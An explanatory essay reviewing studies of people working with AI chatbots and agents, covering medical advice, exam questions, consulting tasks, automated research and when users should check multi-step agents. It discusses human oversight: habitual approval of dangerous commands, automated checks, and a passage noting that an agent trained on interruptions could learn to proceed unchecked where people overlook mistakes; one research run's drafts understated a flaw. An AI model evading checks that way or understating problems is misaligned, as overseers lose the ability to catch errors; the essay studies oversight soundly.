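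The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases on average. People using a model did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as people without one. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using a model did so far less often, and also less often than people without one, whose odds of success were 1.76 times as high. That ratio implies that people without a model succeeded in a little under half of cases.

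The models' score fell by about 26 percentage points because no relevant condition came up in the conversation. It fell by at least another 34 because people left relevant conditions out of their final answers even after the model had mentioned them.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the person's opening message left out necessary information, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be. The models also made mistakes. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

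A sick person at home has nobody to write the full scenario, so the 94.9% is not a realistic alternative for them. The comparison with search engines is closer to the choice that patients face. The scoring may also have favoured the models. An answer needed only one relevant condition to count as correct, and people listed just 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed more would have had more chances to include a right one.

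The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores did not show which scenarios real people would find difficult. Testing only with simulated patients would have missed many of the failures that occurred with real people.

### Exam questions turned into conversations

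Chang and colleagues measured all three scores on 396 questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants earned 10 cents for each right answer. The table shows the percentage of right answers when people went straight to the chatbot. The scores for people working alone differ between the two halves of the table because different people were assigned to each model.

| Subject | Person (GPT-4o group) | GPT-4o | Together | Person (Llama group) | Llama 3.1 8B | Together |
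|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 78 | 99 | 92 | 81 | 88 | 86 |
| High-school mathematics | 41 | 85 | 70 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| College mathematics | 28 | 73 | 52 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| Physics | 55 | 97 | 84 | 46 | 62 | 67 |
| Moral scenarios | 73 | 72 | 79 | 79 | 49 | 72 |

In four of the five subjects, people with GPT-4o did significantly better than people alone and significantly worse than GPT-4o alone. With the weaker Llama model, people mostly scored close to the better partner. None of the ten human-model pairs beat both partners by a statistically significant margin, although several scored slightly higher than both.

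Some participants answered each question alone before they used the chatbot. With its help, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers but changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, someone who is right 60% of the time alone would be right about 76% of the time with the chatbot, but someone who is right more than about 84% of the time alone would do worse with it. The rates may well differ for stronger participants, so the 84% is only a rough guide.

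Most of the harm seems to have come from the conversation rather than from people overruling a right answer. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer, on questions that GPT-4o always got right when given their full text. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, a wrong answer in 21%, and no clear answer in 43%. People often asked a slightly different question or left out a necessary number.

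The researchers had switched off copying and pasting, which probably made this worse. They wanted to imitate someone who has a question but no text to paste. But a taxpayer with a form in front of her could upload it.

An earlier experiment did find synergy. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) studied how people could supervise a model that knows more than they do. It used a simplified version of *sandwiching*, a design the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. In sandwiching, the model's ability lies between that of ordinary people and that of experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model, and the experts check how well they did only at the end. Bowman and colleagues used an answer key instead of experts.

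On exam questions, people scored 57% alone and 75% with an unreliable chatbot, whose best score alone was 66%. On questions about a long story they had only five minutes to read, people scored 49% alone and 77% with the chatbot, whose best score alone was 67%.

These participants had unusual advantages. They saw the right answer after every question and had 100 questions to practise on, so they could learn that the model was good at facts and bad at arithmetic. Some asked it about each option in a separate conversation to see whether it contradicted itself. Each analysis also included only four participants. The researchers had left out one person per task who did better alone than the model, because the design requires people who know less than the model. The experiment shows that a person and a model can do better together than either does alone, but it doesn't show that ordinary users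 will achieve this.

### Consultants inside and outside the model's range

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) tested 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Their "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary between tasks where AI improves people's work and tasks where it makes that work worse, even when the tasks seem equally hard. Some consultants had no AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 with a short introduction to writing prompts.

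On 18 tasks inside the frontier, ranging from creative to analytical, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. The quality of their work also improved by up to about 40%, according to MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?*

For the other test, the researchers and the firm chose a business case that they expected GPT-4 to get wrong. Consultants had to combine a spreadsheet with interview notes to solve it. *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026) reports that 84.5% of consultants got it right without AI, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI, an average drop of 19 percentage points.

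This result shows the risk of relying on the averages in the meta-analysis, where pairs tended to do best when the person was the stronger partner. The consultants were working in their own field and were very good at this case, but access to a model that was bad at it still made them worse.

The experiment had no group in which GPT-4 worked alone, so it can't show whether the consultants added anything on the 18 tasks where GPT-4 helped them. A single case also can't show how common such traps are in consulting, especially since the researchers went looking for one. The working paper came out in September 2023, according to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026). A current model might well solve the case, which would mean that the frontier has moved and consultants have to locate it again.

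### Human decisions in automated research

In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) used a more recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to carry out whole social science studies. AI agents thought of a research question, analysed one of four datasets and wrote a paper. They either worked without interruption or needed a person to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the decision to publish. Three experts found critical failures, such as invented references or conclusions that the data didn't support, in 72 of 100 runs without the person and 16 of 100 with the person.

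However, the model wrote its own code to prepare and analyse the data when it worked without the person, whereas fixed programs did this work when the person was involved. Comparing 72% with 16% therefore can't show how much the person contributed. A smaller experiment varied the person's involvement and the use of fixed programs separately, with 20 runs for each combination. The table shows the share of runs with a critical failure.

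| | Person approves three decisions | No person |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

On average, adding the person lowered the failure rate by 20 percentage points, and using fixed programs lowered it by 30. With so few runs, the 20-point drop could be luck, while the effect of the fixed programs is clearer. These results don't fit the paper's title very well. Zhu and colleagues also see signs that the two features work better together than separately, but they call this exploratory because it depends on about two runs.

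The scoring also favours the supervised version. If the person refused to publish a flawed paper, the run counted as a success because the error went no further. In the main experiment, 35 of the 100 supervised runs lacked a credible method for establishing cause and effect, but only 16 counted as failures, presumably because the person stopped the other papers. Judged on method alone, supervision cut the failure rate from 69% to 35%, a large improvement but smaller than the fourfold one in the headline figures.

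Counting a refusal as a success makes sense if the aim is to keep bad research out of journals, but it would give a perfect score to a person who refused every paper. To judge the supervised version, a research institute would also need to know how many good papers it produced and how much of the person's time each one took. It would want to know how researchers do without the agents too, but the experiment had no group working without them.

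### When the model is better than its checker

A person who is useful for checking one model may do harm when she checks a better one. Suppose a model gets a share *p* of questions right, and a person rejects a share *d* of its wrong answers and *f* of its right ones. When she rejects a wrong answer, her own replacement is right with probability *k*. When she rejects a right answer and there is only one right answer, her replacement must be wrong. Her changes therefore alter the share of right answers by

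(1 − p)dk − pf

If a checker rejects half of a model's wrong answers and fixes 60% of those, but also replaces 5% of its right answers with wrong ones, she raises the accuracy of an 80% accurate model to 82%. With the same skills, she lowers the accuracy of a 90% accurate model to 88.5%. The break-even point is about 86%. The better model has fewer errors for her to correct and more right answers for her to spoil. In practice, its remaining errors may also be harder to spot.

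Something like this may already happen in medicine. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

The calculation assumes that she replaces a rejected answer with her own guess. If she consults a reliable source instead, her false alarms will mostly slow her down rather than make her less accurate.

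Accuracy also gives every error the same weight. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that including people may still be worthwhile where rare errors are extremely harmful, as in radiology or bail decisions, even if the AI is more accurate on average. Suppose a model makes 30 errors in 1,000 answers. Two of them cost $5,000 each and the others $10 each, for a total of $10,280. A checker who corrects one of the $5,000 errors but makes ten right answers wrong, at $10 each, lowers accuracy from 97% to 96.1% but cuts the losses to $5,380. She can only do this if she is good at recognising the serious errors, which an experiment has to measure separately.

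A person may also know things the model doesn't. Most three-way comparisons don't measure this advantage because they give the model the complete question. A chatbot that has only seen "when are my taxes due?" doesn't know that the taxpayer moved in July. But the medical trial shows how easily people leave out such facts, so her knowledge helps only if she mentions it or notices that the answer ignores it.

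Other decisions have no single correct answer. A model may estimate the risk of a penalty better than the taxpayer can, but whether she would rather take that risk or pay an adviser depends on what she values. We can't use an accuracy score to decide who should make that choice.

Organisations may also want someone to be responsible for the result. That person won't improve the answers if she approves everything, so she needs the time and authority to refuse. In one run by Zhu and colleagues, the agents studied whether a Chinese health-insurance scheme had reduced inflammation. A statistical test showed that the people in the scheme and the comparison group were already following different trends before it began, which ruled out the planned conclusion. Early drafts understated the problem, and the person responsible refused to approve the paper.

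## Where to check in tasks with many steps

If the taxpayer asks an AI agent to prepare her whole return, it downloads forms, copies figures, decides which state should get the return and finally files it. She can use the rule for a single answer to decide when a check is worthwhile, but not to choose which of these steps to check after.

If each of 16 steps in a task independently succeeds 98% of the time, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.98¹⁶, or about 72%. At 90% per step, it is about 19%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that small improvements in per-step accuracy compound. An agent that succeeds on 98% of steps has an even chance of completing about 34 steps without an error. At 99%, that rises to about 69 steps.

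Errors are harder to fix when they are caught late. If an agent preparing a tax return picks the wrong state in step 2 and the taxpayer first checks after step 16, she has to search the whole history for the mistake, and the agent has to redo 15 steps. If she checks after every step, the agent has to redo only one, but she spends so much time checking that she might as well do the return herself.

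### Scheduling the checks

For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people use agents for tasks such as booking a trip. Seven disliked checking only at the end. When the result looked wrong, participants usually read the history from the beginning until they found the first error, then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest.

The researchers built a model that minimises the expected time this takes. Its inputs are each step's chance of success and the time needed to confirm a result, inspect one step, explain a correction and redo a step. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i* and next checks after step *j*. She always spends the confirmation time. If the first error was at step *m*, she also inspects steps *i* + 1 to *m*, and the agent redoes steps *m* to *j*. With the same success rate *p* at every step,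 the probability of that case is

p^(m − i − 1) × (1 − p)

The model multiplies the cost of each case by its probability, sums the results, and adds the expected cost of the remaining steps. It works backwards from the last step, which always gets a check, to find the best next checkpoint from each starting point.

The table below applies this formula to evenly spaced checks in a 16-step task. Confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3 seconds, and redoing a step takes 10 seconds. The figures are the expected seconds added to the agent's first run, excluding time spent explaining corrections.

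| Success per step | One check at the end | Every 8 steps | Every 4 steps | Every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 29 | 31 | 47 | 164 |
| 98% | 49 | 42 | 54 | 168 |
| 91% | 187 | 124 | 106 | 196 |

The full model can also space checks unevenly. For a 16-step image-editing task, Zhou and colleagues report that the model places a check after nearly every step when reliability is 70% or lower. The number of checks falls quickly above 80%, and at 99% only the final check remains. When they gave four middle steps a success rate of 75% and the others 90% or 95%, the checks moved closer together around those four steps. Checks move further apart when confirming takes longer or when errors are quicker to find and repair.

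### What the user study measured

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people from a university community, who monitored a simulated agent. The agent filled a shopping cart in 8 steps, edited an image in 12 and played the cooking game Overcooked in 16, with assumed success rates of 87.5%, 91% and 93% per step. Each person did every task once with the scheduled checks and once with a single check at the end. The two versions of each task had different content, but the error was in the same place.

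Scheduled checks cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds. The reduction was 17% for shopping, 7% for image editing and 16% for Overcooked. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the scheduled checks and seven a single check at the end. Some wanted fewer checks on the shopping task because it seemed trivial, although it had the lowest success rate per step.

Almost all of the benefit came from runs with early errors, where scheduled checks cut the time by about 29%. They cut it by about 2% when the error was in the middle and increased it by 4.5% when the error was late. The main comparison used only runs with an error. At the assumed success rates, about a third of runs would have no error, and extra checks would only slow those down, so the average saving in ordinary use would probably be smaller than 13.5%.

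The study compared the schedule only with a check at the end, so it can't show whether the model had found the best places to check. To test this, the researchers simulated schedules with randomly placed checks, with 5,000 runs for each. Schedules with very few or very many checks were slow, and the model's schedule was slightly faster than the best random one. Choosing roughly the right number of checks seems to matter more than placing them exactly. But the simulation shares the model's assumptions, including that users recognise every error when they check. In the earlier study with eight people, participants failed to identify an error in five of 40 trials. Reading the agent's log isn't always enough to catch an error. In one case, the log listed a click on July 4 while the screenshot showed July 9.

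### When step reliability is uncertain or uneven

The schedule depends on success rates that a user can only estimate. If she believes an agent succeeds on 99% of steps, she checks once at the end. If the true rate is 91%, the table shows that checking only at the end takes 81 seconds longer than checking every four steps. If the true rate is 99% and she checks every four steps, she wastes only 18 seconds. So when she is unsure, she should check somewhat more often than her best estimate suggests.

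Reliability may also change during a run. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. The paper presents this as evidence that the risk of an error rises as a run goes on. But it also found that agents rarely recover after an error. If later steps count as wrong because they build on an earlier mistake, average accuracy would fall even if the risk of a first error stayed the same. A rising risk of new errors would be a reason to check more often late in the run, while early mistakes that spread would be a reason to check early.

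Errors aren't independent, either. Sinha and colleagues found that models are more likely to make mistakes when the text they are working from contains their own earlier errors, though reasoning before answering reduces this effect. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that reliability falls faster with task length than it would if errors were independent, and concludes that errors are positively correlated across steps.

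As with repeated runs of the same task, correlation between errors would, on its own, make an error-free run more likely. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with every step certain to succeed, and the other half have a 96% success rate per step. The average success rate per step is still 98%, but 76% of 16-step runs would be free of errors, compared with 72% if every step independently had a 98% chance of success. If the share of error-free runs falls faster with length than independent errors would predict, there must be another cause, such as later steps being harder.

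Correlation makes a fixed schedule less efficient. In this example, a schedule for 98% reliability checks the easy tasks too often and the hard ones too rarely. The user usually can't tell in advance which kind she has, but an error at the first check means the task is hard, so she should check the rest of that run more often. The model by Zhou and colleagues can do this by recalculating the schedule with new success rates after each check.

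### Checking the plan or the actions

Many agents write a plan before they act, and the plan seems a good place for an early check. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six simulated everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm and paying a credit card bill. The agent used GPT-3.5. Some participants could edit its plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both and some neither. Three of the six plans were flawed.

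Most participants trusted the plans whether they were good or not. In the two groups that couldn't edit, the published averages imply that people trusted about 87% of both the flawed plans and the correct ones. He and colleagues suggest that the plans' clear, logical structure made them look right.

The quality of a plan also didn't perfectly predict the result. Without participants' involvement, one flawed plan still led to the right outcome 78% of the time, so trusting it was reasonable. The plan for a trip to Japan was correct, but the agent usually then chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The table shows how often the final result was right.

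| Task | No involvement | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Alarm (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step. A few participants noticed and split the step, while others damaged the correct alarm plan by editing it. The overall averages don't differ reliably.

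He and colleagues conclude that involvement in the actions helps more consistently than involvement in the plan. This conclusion depends heavily on the trip task, the only one where involvement in the actions significantly improved the result. Even there, more than three quarters of the people who reviewed every action ended up with a wrong booking. Participants couldn't return to the plan once the agent had started, so they couldn't add a step they later noticed was missing. A current model would make far fewer of these mistakes, but its plans would look at least as plausible.

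### Approvals and interruptions in real use

Experienced users seem to move from approving actions to watching for problems. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, where a turn is the work the agent does before it stops or the user stops it. Experienced users may be better at noticing problems, but they may also give the agent harder tasks.

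Approving each action provides little protection if people do it out of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to take an action but rejected 39% of plans. Most of the actions were probably safe, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands. They rejected about 17% of those shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests.

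An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic has since made it the default for most users. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, so adding their review would have raised the total to just under 90%. The comparison comes from Anthropic, which sells the product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. The comparison also omits how many safe commands the check blocked.

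Interruption rates are harder to interpret because they don't show whether an interruption was needed. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user had already received enough help. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people using a web agent for 400 tasks. Some stepped in to correct errors, and others to add a preference they hadn't mentioned or to take over before anything could go wrong.

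Low interruption rates don't show that the agent made few errors. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from software developers who agreed to share their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, but they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. Counting only interruptions would miss most of these objections, and neither figure includes errors that nobody noticed. To find out when people should have stepped in, a judge would have to grade the agent's work both where users interrupted and where they didn't.

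This also limits software that learns from users' behavior when to ask for help. Guo and colleagues trained models to predict when a person would intervene, and users rated agents that used these predictions 36.8% more useful. But such a model can also learn to continue without asking where people tend to overlook mistakes.

When people intervene, they rarely take over the whole task. *Atria Dawn* (2026) asked participants to recall the most serious difficulty in each task. Of the 588 difficulties, 76% needed human help, usually more information or a new method, and a person took over in 0.7%.

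### Steps to check at any level of reliability

Redoing a step can't take back a sent email or a filed tax return. Zhou and colleagues account only for time spent and leave mandatory checks on high-stakes actions to future work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that people approve every irreversible action, such as making a purchase or deleting a file, but generally not web searches or file reads.

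An irreversible step can need a check beforehand even when the step is reliable. Filing a tax return may succeed 99.9% of the time, but it also makes every earlier mistake harder to undo. If the agent has taken 16 steps and gets each one right 98% of the time, there is a 28% chance that the return contains an error. If any error costs the taxpayer $200, filing without a check has an expected loss of about $55, so it is worth her spending a good deal of time on the return before she lets the agent file it.

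The check has to come before the action. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) counts it as a failure when an agent hands back control only after consequential actions have begun or finished. Stopping before every irreversible action needn't cause many interruptions. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public service are irreversible, which would be about four in a run of 500. The figure is rough because Claude classified the actions individually. The experiment with dangerous commands suggests that asking people to click "approve" isn't enough. The taxpayer would do better to compare the finished return with her own documents.

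Steps that many later steps depend on also deserve a check, and they often come early. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traced 95 failed runs back to the first mistake that led to the failure. In the larger of its two collections, this mistake typically came 18% of the way through the run. A language model did the tracing, and the method favours early mistakes because it looks for the first one in each chain. But the people who labelled runs in the same collection often marked a later step that had only acted on a wrong assumption already in the plan.

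In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. So if the agent decides early in the task which state should get the taxpayer's return, the taxpayer should check that decision against her address history instead of judging whether the plan sounds sensible.

Returning the agent to the point just before its mistake would have been enough to fix 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the mistake came from the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it. The taxpayer therefore has to correct the state in the agent's instructions before the agent redoes the steps that depend on it.
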